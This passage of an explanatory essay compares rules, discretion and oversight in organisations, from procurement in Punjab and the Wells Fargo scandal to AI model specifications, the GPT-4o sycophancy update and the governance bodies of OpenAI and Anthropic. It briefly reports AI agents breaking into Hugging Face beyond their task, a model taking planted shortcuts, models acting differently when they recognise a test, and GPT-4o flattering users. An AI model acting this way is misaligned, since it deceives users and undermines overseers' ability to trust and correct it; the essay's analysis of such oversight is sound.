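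According to the study's 2014 version, the practices behind the incentives score included subjective evaluation, in which supervisors assess staff using their own judgement. The study therefore doesn't cleanly compare numbers with human judgement, and some of the harm may have come from officials trying to please their superiors.

Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2018), in *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, found the same pattern across 3,600 projects in Ghana. More autonomy was associated with more completed projects, while more incentives and monitoring were associated with fewer. They attribute the latter partly to officials having several tasks and lobbying their superiors. Finding the pattern in a second country makes coincidence less likely, but this evidence is also correlational.

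### Procurement officers in Punjab

In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) tested discretion by assigning it at random. They worked with the government of Punjab, a Pakistani province of 110 million people, where each public office has an officer who buys supplies such as paper and cleaning products. Before a supplier gets paid, the local branch of the Accountant General, an independent federal agency, must approve the purchase, and it can delay approval by asking for more documents.

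The stated purpose of procurement is value for money. But when the researchers asked officers what would damage their careers, the officers named incomplete paperwork as a severe problem much more often than overpaying. This resembles Merton's displacement of goals, except that the officers had good reason to put the paperwork first.

The experiment divided 600 officers in 26 districts into four groups. Officers in the first group gained autonomy. They could spend 100,000 rupees, about $1,000, without prior approval, and for other purchases a checklist limited the documents the monitor could demand. Officers in the second group competed for bonuses of up to two months' salary, which a committee awarded based on value for money. The third group had both the autonomy and the chance of a bonus, and the fourth continued as before.

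Autonomy alone lowered prices by about 9 percent. Officers bought the same varieties of goods as before, so they weren't saving money by choosing worse ones. Performance pay alone lowered prices by about 3 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers compared more than 21,000 purchases of 25 standard goods, and random visits to offices found no misreporting of what officers had bought.

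These goods are unusually easy to compare, whereas an official with discretion over a bridge contract could save money in ways nobody would notice for years. The quality check also covered only the type of item, so it couldn't show whether an office received the paper it needed.

The effects varied with how promptly monitors approved purchases. Bandiera and colleagues measured delay by the share of purchases each district's monitor had approved in the last month of the financial year, just before unspent budgets lapsed. Performance pay lowered prices by 6 percent under prompt monitors. It had no effect where monitors left more than 48 percent of purchases until the last month, probably because officers there had little control over the price. Autonomy had no effect under the most prompt monitors but lowered prices by up to 20 percent under the slowest.

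The researchers decided on this comparison after talking to participants rather than before the experiment, so it is weaker evidence than the average effect. But the mechanism is plausible, because suppliers charge more when they expect to wait for their money, and autonomy also reduced very long delays.

### Who should have authority

Bandiera and colleagues explain their results with a model in which officers and monitors may each be aligned or misaligned with the purpose. A misaligned person may be corrupt or just slow. The table gives the prices they use to illustrate the model, with 100 as the lowest price a supplier would accept.

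| | Aligned monitor | Misaligned monitor | No monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned officer | 100 | 135 | 100 |
| Misaligned officer | 113 | 138 | 123 |

A bad monitor adds 35 to the price when the officer is good, which is more than the 10 a good monitor saves when the officer is bad. If both are bad, the price is higher than with a bad officer alone, because both can take a share or cause delays.

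Suppose half of the officers are misaligned, and let m be the share of misaligned monitors. Removing the monitor then changes the average price by

5 − 30m.

Autonomy raises the price by 5 if every monitor is aligned, but lowers it by 10 if half are misaligned. Monitoring is worthwhile only if more than five in six monitors are aligned. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why authority should go to whoever is better aligned with the purpose, and why a monitor with a veto has to be clearly better than the person they monitor.

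A country's general level of corruption is therefore a poor guide to how much discretion officials should have. Bandiera and colleagues cite research by Bosio and others finding that laws restricting procurement work well in most low-income countries and do harm in richer ones. This does not necessarily mean that Punjab needed tighter control, because the people exercising that control may be no more reliable than the officers.

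The experiment doesn't contradict the evidence from Gujarat that independent checks work. It freed officers in Punjab from someone who could hold up a purchase, but they still faced the usual audit of their cash spending after the year ended.

### Managers' judgement in Pakistani schools

An organisation that gives people discretion may still want to reward those who use it well. In *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, Andrabi and Brown (2025) compared managers' judgement with a numerical target in 234 private schools in Pakistan. Over 18 months, teachers in one group received a flat 5 percent raise. In the other two groups, the raise ranged from 0 to 10 percent, based on a manager's rating in one and on how much the teacher's pupils improved on tests in the other.

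Performance pay raised test scores by 0.09 standard deviations, whether it depended on the tests or on managers' ratings. But where pay depended on the tests, pupils enjoyed learning less and were more likely to say they wanted to change schools. Recordings showed that teachers in these schools spent five times as much class time on test preparation and also shouted and punished more. Pay based on managers' ratings had a small positive effect on pupils' social and emotional development.

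The teachers thought a manager's opinion was at least as reliable as a test. In their view, test scores depended heavily on things they couldn't control, whereas a manager could see how hard they were working. Andrabi and Brown estimate that differences in noise and distortion explain about two-thirds of the gap between the two schemes.

The benefit of subjective evaluation to pupils depended on the managers, and the researchers could not detect any under the worst 20 percent of them. Managers in the schools studied also spent about a third of their time on tasks such as observing teachers and giving feedback. A head office that rates hundreds of people it rarely meets can't expect the same result.

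### Favouritism and lobbying

A supervisor's rating also becomes a proxy target when pay or promotion depends on it. People can raise it by doing good work, by doing work the supervisor happens to notice, or by flattery. In *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, de Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters among 3,785 junior civil servants in China. Each had two supervisors, and a good evaluation could help turn a two-year contract into a permanent job.

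The researchers chose one of two supervisors at random as the evaluator. They told some employees who it was at the start of the year and the others only at the end. They never told the supervisors. The evaluator rated employees 0.24 standard deviations higher than the other supervisor did, but only when the employees knew who the evaluator was.

Employees who knew who their evaluator was put more effort into that person's tasks. The evidence that they also used flattery is only suggestive, partly because people hide it. Concealing the evaluator's identity raised colleagues' ratings of employees' performance by about as much as the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Colleagues' opinions didn't affect promotion, so employees had little reason to court them, and the ratings provided a separate check on performance.

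This gives real-world support to Ederer and colleagues' coin toss, since employees who didn't know whose opinion would count did more of the work that both supervisors valued. But hiding which supervisor will decide can't prevent behaviour that both would reward, such as withholding bad news when neither wants to hear it.

Personal judgement can go wrong even without lobbying, because an honest manager may favour people who resemble her without noticing it. Andrabi and Brown cite earlier evidence that managers, particularly in education, can be biased towards certain groups. In their experiment, they found no sign that teachers expected more favouritism or gender bias from ratings than from test scores. That is reassuring about trust in the scheme, but bias could still exist, since teachers may not know how their manager rates everyone else.

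An organisation can look for bias in managers' ratings by having a second person rate a sample of the work, or by comparing the ratings of different groups with a measure that doesn't affect pay. These checks take time, and a gap between groups doesn't prove bias, because the groups may have done different work. But they can show which managers' decisions deserve a closer look.

Discretion also makes decisions harder to challenge. Someone who loses a benefit under a fixed rule can show that the official misapplied the rule. If the official was free to use her judgement, the claimant has to show that the judgement was unreasonable. Written reasons and a right of appeal help, though officials may then write reasons mainly to protect themselves. The argument for rules is stronger where equal treatment is part of the purpose, as with taxes or pensions, than where individual cases vary widely,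 as in medicine.

### AI objectives as incomplete contracts

Developers of AI systems also have to decide how much to write down and how much to leave to judgement. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare an AI system's objective to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't cover every situation. In their example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way and the reward doesn't account for vases, the robot has no reason to avoid it. A human worker would walk around the vase even if her contract didn't cover it, because law and custom supply the missing terms.

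Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that developers can't keep an AI system to its purpose just by writing better objectives, because they can't foresee everything an objective should cover. The system also has to infer what people would take its instructions to imply, and act on it. This is more realistic than writing a complete objective, and language models have already learned a great deal about human norms. But norms differ between communities, so someone still has to decide which ones the system should follow.

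An agent can also know a norm without caring about it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face knew that the attack was outside their task. In Besley and Ghatak's terms, they had too little motivation to follow the mission when they could get a high score by departing from it. A human worker avoids the vase partly because she would feel bad about breaking it or might lose her job.

### Rules and judgement in AI specifications

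In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. In it, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules and explains the reasons for its guidance, but keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable and harder to argue a model out of, but argues that they fail in situations nobody foresaw, and that training a model to follow a rule where it makes no sense may teach the wrong lesson. For example, a model that always recommends professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, may learn to put protecting itself first. The earlier research on models trained to write insecure code gives this argument some support, since the models' wider misbehaviour depended on the reason given for the code.

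OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that more capable models need judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Models should normally treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want, within firm limits that OpenAI sets.

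The two companies now combine rules and judgement in similar ways. Fixed rules make most sense where a mistake would be disastrous and the forbidden act is easy to recognise, as with helping to build a biological weapon. They make less sense for preventing excessive bluntness with a grieving user, which is hard to recognise and not disastrous.

Both companies also want a model to accept human oversight even when it conflicts with the model's judgement. This follows from the condition in Punjab that authority should go to whoever's aims are closer to the purpose, because a developer can't yet reliably tell how close a model's aims are. Besley and Ghatak could assume that employers see what motivates their workers, but a developer has to infer a model's motivation from its behaviour, which may change when the model recognises a test.

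Training can also weaken the judgement it is meant to improve. If a model's score depends on an evaluator's approval, training favours whatever that evaluator notices and likes, much as the Chinese civil servants favoured tasks from the supervisor who would rate them. Using many different evaluators should reduce flattery aimed at one person's tastes, but it won't remove flattery that almost everyone enjoys.

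### Whether a model's judgement holds under pressure

The evidence that trained judgement survives pressure is mixed. In the experiment with AI organisations, Claude Opus 4.1 behaved less ethically in a team than alone, though the gap largely disappeared with the next version. Claude Fable 5.2 took a planted shortcut far less often when the prompt mentioned a benchmark, so it was able to avoid the shortcut but didn't do so consistently.

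The improvement between versions of Claude suggests that training can make judgement more robust. None of these tests compared a model trained on reasons with an otherwise identical model trained on rules, so they can't show which approach is more robust. A useful comparison would put both models under the same pressure, such as a deadline or colleagues who ignore objections, in a setting that neither recognises as a test. It would also include cases that the rules don't cover, because the main argument for judgement is that it works better in those cases.

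The Punjab experiment suggests how a developer could extend discretion in the meantime. Officers gained full authority over a small sum, and auditors could still examine the spending afterwards. A developer can let an agent act alone where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, then let it do more alone if it performs well in real use. Actions that nobody can undo, such as releasing private data, need approval in advance from a reviewer who answers promptly enough that people aren't tempted to work around the check.

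## Bodies with the power to overrule the numbers

A reviewer who must approve an AI agent's irreversible actions is a small guardian body. Larger ones, such as risk departments and company boards, may have to stop an organisation from pursuing a target while the figures still look good. Many are given this role without the power to carry it out. A VA regional office, for example, failed for years to get the Phoenix VA to follow the scheduling rules.

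### How to design a guardian body

A guardian that reads only management's reports learns what management wants it to know. It also needs to see complaints and raw data and talk to junior staff, without having to ask permission. Outside evaluators of AI companies have the same problem when the company controls the evidence.

An oversight body's powers have to suit the problem. A board that can dismiss the chief executive is very powerful, but it can't sensibly do so every time a product worries someone. Directors will far more readily use a much smaller power, such as delaying one product for two weeks.

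Whoever appoints, pays and can dismiss a guardian has power over it. If the head of a division decides her risk officer's bonus, he will hesitate to take a problem to her boss. It helps if he has a fixed term and someone outside the division sets his pay. But somebody must still be able to remove a guardian who is lazy or corrupt.

The guardian's charter also has to specify who can change the guardian's powers. If management can change them with an ordinary vote, they may last only until the first serious disagreement, but if nobody can change them, the founders' mistakes become permanent. Common compromises require a very large majority of shareholders or the consent of a public official.

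If a safety committee is itself judged only by the delays it causes, it will learn to approve things. If it has to raise a certain number of objections each year, it will find trivial ones. A better method is to review a sample of its decisions, including approvals, and ask whether the committee had good reasons at the time.

### Sales goals at Wells Fargo

In September 2016 the American bank Wells Fargo received $185 million in penalties. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) reports that the misconduct involved 1.5 million bank accounts and 565,000 credit cards that customers had not agreed to. The bank's independent directors then hired a law firm, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors published the results in the *Sales Practices Investigation Report*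 (Wells Fargo, 2017).

The misconduct took place in the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches and that Carrie Tolstedt headed from 2007. People there called its sales goals "50/50 plans", because its leaders expected only half of the regions to meet them. Frequent reports ranked managers against one another. In January the daily targets went up, so bankers held back accounts from December and made lists of friends and relatives they could sell to. Employees who broke the rules blamed this pressure more often than the bonuses.

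The division already had a measure that could have revealed the problem: the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial amount of money. People rarely fund an account they didn't want. That share fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, and every January from 2008 it was below the year's average. In Florida it had fallen to about 71 percent by September 2012. Senior leaders tolerated unfunded accounts as a by-product of selling, and worried that stricter standards would also lose them good sales. Employees could also manipulate the measure. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the regulators that fined the bank, found that some had moved customers' money into unauthorised accounts to make them look funded.

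Many people at the bank knew that something was wrong. Regional leaders told Tolstedt's team that the goals were unrealistic and were leading to accounts that nobody used. The human resources department had records of the dismissals but no way to combine them, and the bank's employment lawyers understood the causes of the misconduct fairly well. Auditors tested the division's controls, found most of them effective, and did not think it was their job to ask why employees were cheating. Well into 2015, many in these departments believed the practices did not harm customers, because they counted only financial harm such as fees and penalties.

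None of these people could make the division stop. Wells Fargo let each business run itself, under the motto "run it like you own it", and each business's risk managers answered mainly to its head. The directors concluded that the bank's chief risk officer, who depended on Tolstedt's risk officer for information, could do little more than "cajole and persuade".

The chief executive, John Stumpf, and the board could both have intervened, but Stumpf admired Tolstedt and blamed a few bad employees. Management first listed sales practices among its noteworthy risks in February 2014, after critical newspaper articles. The board's risk committee later asked how many employees the whole division had dismissed over sales practices. In May 2015 management told the committee 230, though the division had dismissed 1,327 people in 2014 alone. The board learned only from the settlements in September 2016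 that the total since 2011 was about 5,300. By October 2015 the board already had serious doubts about Tolstedt, and the independent directors concede that it should have pushed Stumpf harder to replace her.

The bank then abolished its product sales goals and began paying branch staff for customer service. It moved 4,100 risk employees out of the business units in 2016 and planned to move another 1,100 the next year. The division's head of human resources now reported to headquarters instead of the division's head. The board separated the jobs of chairman and chief executive and created an ethics office that reports to it at least twice a year. The board also dismissed five executives and took back or cut more than $180 million in pay.

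The investigation had its own conflict of interest. According to the California State Assembly, the four directors who ran it included the board's chair and the chair of its risk committee. Bloxham (2017), in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, judged that the report failed to get at the root causes or restore trust. The report criticises the board on three points but puts most of the blame on managers. Shareholders re-elected all 12 of the directors who had been on the board when the penalties came, although one firm that advises shareholders on how to vote had recommended removing all of them and another had opposed six.

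The Federal Reserve imposed the heavier sanction in February 2018, when it barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until the bank improved its governance and risk management. It did not lift the limit until June 2025. The risk committee had asked for one number and received another, but the Federal Reserve could restrict the whole bank until it was satisfied.

### The GPT-4o update

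On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of how the update got through its checks.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

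Most of the tests before the launch had good results. In one, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. But this test relied on users' approval, as the training had, so it was likely to miss the fault, which was that the model flattered users too much to win their approval. None of the launch tests measured flattery, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

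OpenAI also has experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than flattery. The company had to decide whether these impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about a day.

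The testers could raise a concern but not stop the launch. OpenAI says that "we" made the decision but does not say who had final authority. Afterwards, it committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality even when its user tests look good, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and adding tests for flattery. It did not name a person or team with the authority to block a launch.

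The decision was less obviously wrong beforehand than it looks now. Suppose that one in 20 updates that pass the numerical tests is harmful, and that testers are uneasy about 80 percent of the harmful updates and 20 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 updates, they would be uneasy about 40 harmful ones and 190 harmless ones, so their unease would be right only 17 percent of the time. If a delay costs D and lets the company fix any fault, and a harmful launch costs H, waiting is worthwhile when

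0.17H > D,

or when a harmful launch costs nearly six times as much as a delay. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, some of whom ask it about their mental health, it probably does. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so nobody outside can put real numbers into this calculation.

The person who decides also risks being blamed either way. If she expects blame B for a harmful launch and C for a delay, she has a personal reason to wait only when 0.17B > C. Colleagues notice every delay, but they may see a bad launch that passed all the tests as nobody's fault. In that case C is large and B is small, so she will launch updates that the company should have held back. The company can raise B by making one named person responsible for the decision, and lower C by protecting her from complaints about lost time.

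### Benefit corporations and foundation owners

The fraud at Wells Fargo eventually cost its shareholders money, so their interests gave the board a reason to stop it. A company with a public mission can have a harder problem, because profit may be the proxy that displaces its purpose, and shareholders may welcome that. Some companies have changed their charters or their ownership to prevent this.

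The mildest of these changes is to become a *public benefit corporation* under the law of Delaware, where many American companies register. Directors must then balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this, and in a listed company they need to hold 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts accept almost any balance chosen by directors who are well informed and have no personal interest in the outcome. The law therefore protects directors who want to put the mission first, but gives nobody much power to make other directors do so.

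Danone, the French food company, adopted a similar legal status in 2020. Less than a year later, its board removed the chief executive who had championed the change, after investment funds complained about the company's results. Danone kept its stated mission, but having one did not prevent the removal.

Under foundation ownership, a founder gives a controlling stake in a company to a foundation, which has no owners and must follow the purpose in its charter. Foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Other investors can buy shares but can't outvote the foundation. Under Danish law, the foundation's board needs the authorities' consent to change its purpose.

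### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, and each has added a guardian body that chooses directors. OpenAI's is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees. The main terms come from Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October before selling shares to the public.

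| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Power over the company's board | Appoints and removes every director | Elects and removes a majority, currently four of seven |
| Power over releases | Its safety committee can halt one | None of its own |
| Financial stake | 26 percent of the company | None |
| Who chooses its members | Its own board | The existing trustees |
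| Main counterweight | Many of its directors also sit on the company's board | The founders have 50.1 percent of the general vote |

OpenAI's safety committee has more precisely defined powers. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI can't rewrite the memorandum alone, though a later attorney general might enforce it less strictly. Normally, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether it is safe to release. The committee therefore has to overrule a decision that management has already made.

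The overlap between the two boards weakens the committee's position, since people who approve a product plan as directors of the company may later have to judge it as directors of the foundation. The foundation's stake in the company creates a second conflict, because the foundation will have more to spend on charity if the company's value rises. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for these directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has taken some precautions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

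Anthropic divides power between its trust and its founders. The trust holds a single Class T share, whose only use is to elect and remove most of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors, however many ordinary shares the public buys. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders can't agree, their votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. The trust's share has no end date, but the founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in their company.

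The trust can stop Anthropic's decisions only indirectly, although *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes it as able to stop them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus explicitly gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and replace directors. Before the share sale, Anthropic also had to notify them in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gave them time to act through the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave decisions about dangerous models to the board.

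A majority of four out of seven can also be lost through a single vacancy. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board had only three directors from the trust in early October 2026, because one had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. For months, the trust therefore lacked the majority it was entitled to. The other three seats belonged to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and an investors' representative. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

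Even with all its seats filled, the trust needs the votes of all four of its directors if the other three side with management. If each of the four independently has a 90 percent chance of voting against management, the chance that all four do is only 66 percent. The trustees could replace a director who disagreed with them, but perhaps not before the company released the model in question.

### How Anthropic could change the trust's powers

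Anthropic's original trust agreement could change in three ways, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees and shareholders could agree on an amendment. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. A large majority of shareholders could also amend the agreement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic intended this last route as a failsafe against bad trustees, and the required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful.

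The failsafe was not in the company's certificate of incorporation. loops found that before the share sale, the certificate let Anthropic convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several kinds of shareholders agreed. Any way to override the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, so investors and the public couldn't check how large a majority it took.

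The prospectus introduced a new group of voters, employees other than the founders. They receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This arrangement protects the trust from outside investors, but much less in a dispute with management, because employees may have large shareholdings and strong loyalties to the people who hired them.

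Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once their special share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of them elected at a time. If the trust's share passes to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors will still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but those provisions would then depend on the same weak legal duty as any other benefit corporation's.

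### Evidence from Danish foundations

The best evidence on whether such ownership changes a company's conduct comes from Denmark. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that companies owned by foundations kept the same owner for longer, replaced their managers less often and borrowed less than other Danish companies. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour and survived longer. Earlier work by Thomsen and Caspar Rose on companies listed in Copenhagen found that foundation ownership was not associated with worse financial results. This is surprising because the people who run a foundation don't get rich if the company does well.

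Henry Hansmann and Thomsen compared 113 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008. Companies were more profitable when their foundation kept more distance from them, for instance by having fewer people on both boards. The researchers suggest that distance makes a foundation's directors look at the company as an outside owner would. This is a reason to worry about OpenAI's overlapping boards, although the study measured profit, which is not what OpenAI's foundation is supposed to protect.

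Selection could explain much of the Danish pattern, because owners weren't assigned at random. A founder who gives a company to a foundation probably already cared about its long-term survival and ran it accordingly. The company also had to be successful enough to be worth giving away. Some of the results may reflect the founders' financial choices more than the foundation's judgement. For example, a company with plenty of cash and little debt is easier to hand to an owner that can't raise new money. Comparing firms of similar size in the same industry accounts for some of these differences but not for the founder's character.

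Stable ownership is a more plausible effect of the structure itself, because a foundation can't easily sell a company its charter requires it to keep. The evidence is weaker on whether a foundation will give up profit for a mission. A patient company with little debt may still be trying to make as much money as possible over 50 years. The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power most visibly in October 2025, when Novo Nordisk was losing ground in the market for weight-loss drugs and the foundation wanted faster change. The company's chair and six other directors agreed to leave after a dispute over how much of the board to replace.

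American data on founders' control has the same limits. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies going public with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand extra votes, and a rising share price doesn't show that a company kept to its mission.

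### Capture, entrenchment and unused powers

Critics of guardian bodies worry first about capture. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees now choose their own successors, as when they appointed Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve. This keeps management from picking new trustees, though people often choose successors who resemble themselves. The trustees' pay of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year gives them a reason to stay, but they get no shares and have careers and reputations elsewhere.

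An honest, independent overseer may still not know what to look for. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. Besides Bernanke, its members in late October 2026 were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank and a physicist. They can hire experts or rely on outside evaluators, as boards do with auditors, but they still need to know enough to recognise when an expert is avoiding the question.

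Oversight bodies can also end up relying on a proxy. At Wells Fargo, dismissals for sales violations fell by 30 percent from 2014 to 2015, which could have meant less misconduct or that managers were looking for it less. Directors should sometimes ask for information that nobody has prepared for them. In this case, a director could have asked to see the funding rates, or telephoned 50 customers with new accounts, to find out which explanation was right.

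The opposite worry to capture is entrenchment, where nobody can influence the guardians. Each of Anthropic's founders could give away 98 percent of their shares and keep a say in the controlling vote. Their defenders can reply that the arrangement protects the mission only if investors can't buy control. But the same votes would protect founders who had lost sight of the mission, and the trust can't outvote them on general shareholder matters. Ending the special share when most of the founders leave limits how long this can last, though it could still be decades. Requiring the trust's consent to renew the founders' votes every ten years would be a stronger safeguard.

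A board's legal right to dismiss a chief executive gives it little real power if the staff will leave with him. On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that then controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later found that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust and not over AI safety, so the episode doesn't show how a dispute about a dangerous model would end.

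Supporters of such bodies answer that a power can work without being used, because managers drop plans they expect the body to reject. This may well happen, but outsiders can't tell a body that deters plans in this way from one that would never object. The body could show the difference by publishing, after a delay, cases in which its questions changed a launch. It would also benefit from using its smaller powers regularly, because employees who have seen it hold up a few minor releases for a week are less likely to revolt when it holds up a major one.

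## Reviewing and replacing measures

A board that stops a harmful target still has to decide what to use instead. Organisations also have to replace measures that stop being informative, even if nobody has abused them.

### The performance paradox

In 1994 the organisational researchers Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta described the performance paradox. According to Encyclopedia.pub's summary of their theory, organisations keep adding new kinds of performance measures, which tend to correlate only weakly with the old ones. Meyer and Gupta argued that organisations keep control by not knowing exactly what performance is.

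The Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG) lists four reasons why a measure stops separating good performers from bad ones. In positive learning, people improve so much that hardly any bad performance is left to detect. In perverse learning, people find out what the measure covers and manipulate it. In selection, better performers replace poor ones, and they all score about the same. In suppression, people ignore the differences that remain.

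Suppose the true quality of a region's clinics has a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds variation to their scores with a standard deviation of 5 points. Real differences then account for 100/(100 + 25), or 80 percent, of the variance in scores. If the weaker clinics catch up and the standard deviation of true quality falls to 2.5, real differences account for only 20 percent. Clinics' positions in the league table then depend mostly on luck, even though every clinic is good and none has cheated.

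Gaming can compress the scores in the same way, so the region needs a held-back measure, such as an independent patient survey, to tell whether care has improved. If patients also report better care, the region can stop ranking its clinics and just check occasionally that standards haven't slipped. If the survey shows no improvement, the region needs a different measure.

A new measure that agreed closely with the old one would add little, so managers have some reason to want a weak correlation. But the correlation can also be weak because the new measure is mostly noise. An organisation that keeps adding measures and never drops any may end up with 20 that conflict, and a manager can usually find one that looks good. This is an old problem in government. Van Thiel and Leeuw (2002), in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*, noted that states were already spending more attention,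 time and money on measuring performance than ever before.

### Amazon's AI leaderboard

In 2026, employees at Amazon and Meta built leaderboards that ranked their colleagues by how much AI they used. Amazon's was called Kirorank and scored people on their activity in Kiro, the company's AI tool for developers. Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* reports that some employees climbed the ranking by running AI agents on needless tasks, which used up tokens and computing power that Amazon had to pay for.

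No bonus depended on the ranking. Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that Amazon said the leaderboard was never an official or approved tool. The company had told staff that AI use would not count in their performance reviews, but Fortune (2026) reports that several employees worried that managers were watching it anyway. Amazon also wanted more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week. One employee told 404 Media that they cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough. The strength of an incentive evidently depends on what people think will happen to them, whatever the official policy.

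Amazon closed its Kirorank leaderboard at the end of May. The company said the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, while employees suspected it was closed because it was too easy to cheat and too expensive. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that its creators had good intentions but that it had pushed up costs. These explanations are compatible, because once most developers use AI, a usage ranking can do little more to encourage adoption, and the easiest way to rise further is to waste tokens.

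Meta's leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", covered about 85,000 workers, who used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million each. Fortune (2026) reports that the employee who ran the leaderboard took it down two days after the press wrote about it, because people had shared its data outside the company.

Amazon replaced raw token counts with "normalised deployments", which track how regularly engineers use AI to write useful code. It also kept several older metrics. In October, Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, listed token usage, adoption of AI tools, and counts of code changes and reviews. He called these metrics "deeply flawed" and warned that they could raise costs and complexity if people treated them as targets. But he wrote that they correlate well with the results that matter, and that Amazon expects this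 to continue "for some time".

That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Good teams may simply have adopted AI sooner, in which case making a weak team use more of it won't necessarily help. Some of the results may be counts of code, which AI can inflate. The correlation may also disappear once people start using AI to be noticed rather than because it helps them.

Terkowitz's advice to managers is more useful. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reports that Terkowitz told them to find out why the lightest users of AI use it so little, and to check whether the heaviest users' output has risen accordingly. The second check would expose a team that uses tokens for show. He also told engineers that it is "a finding, not a failing" if AI doesn't help their work.

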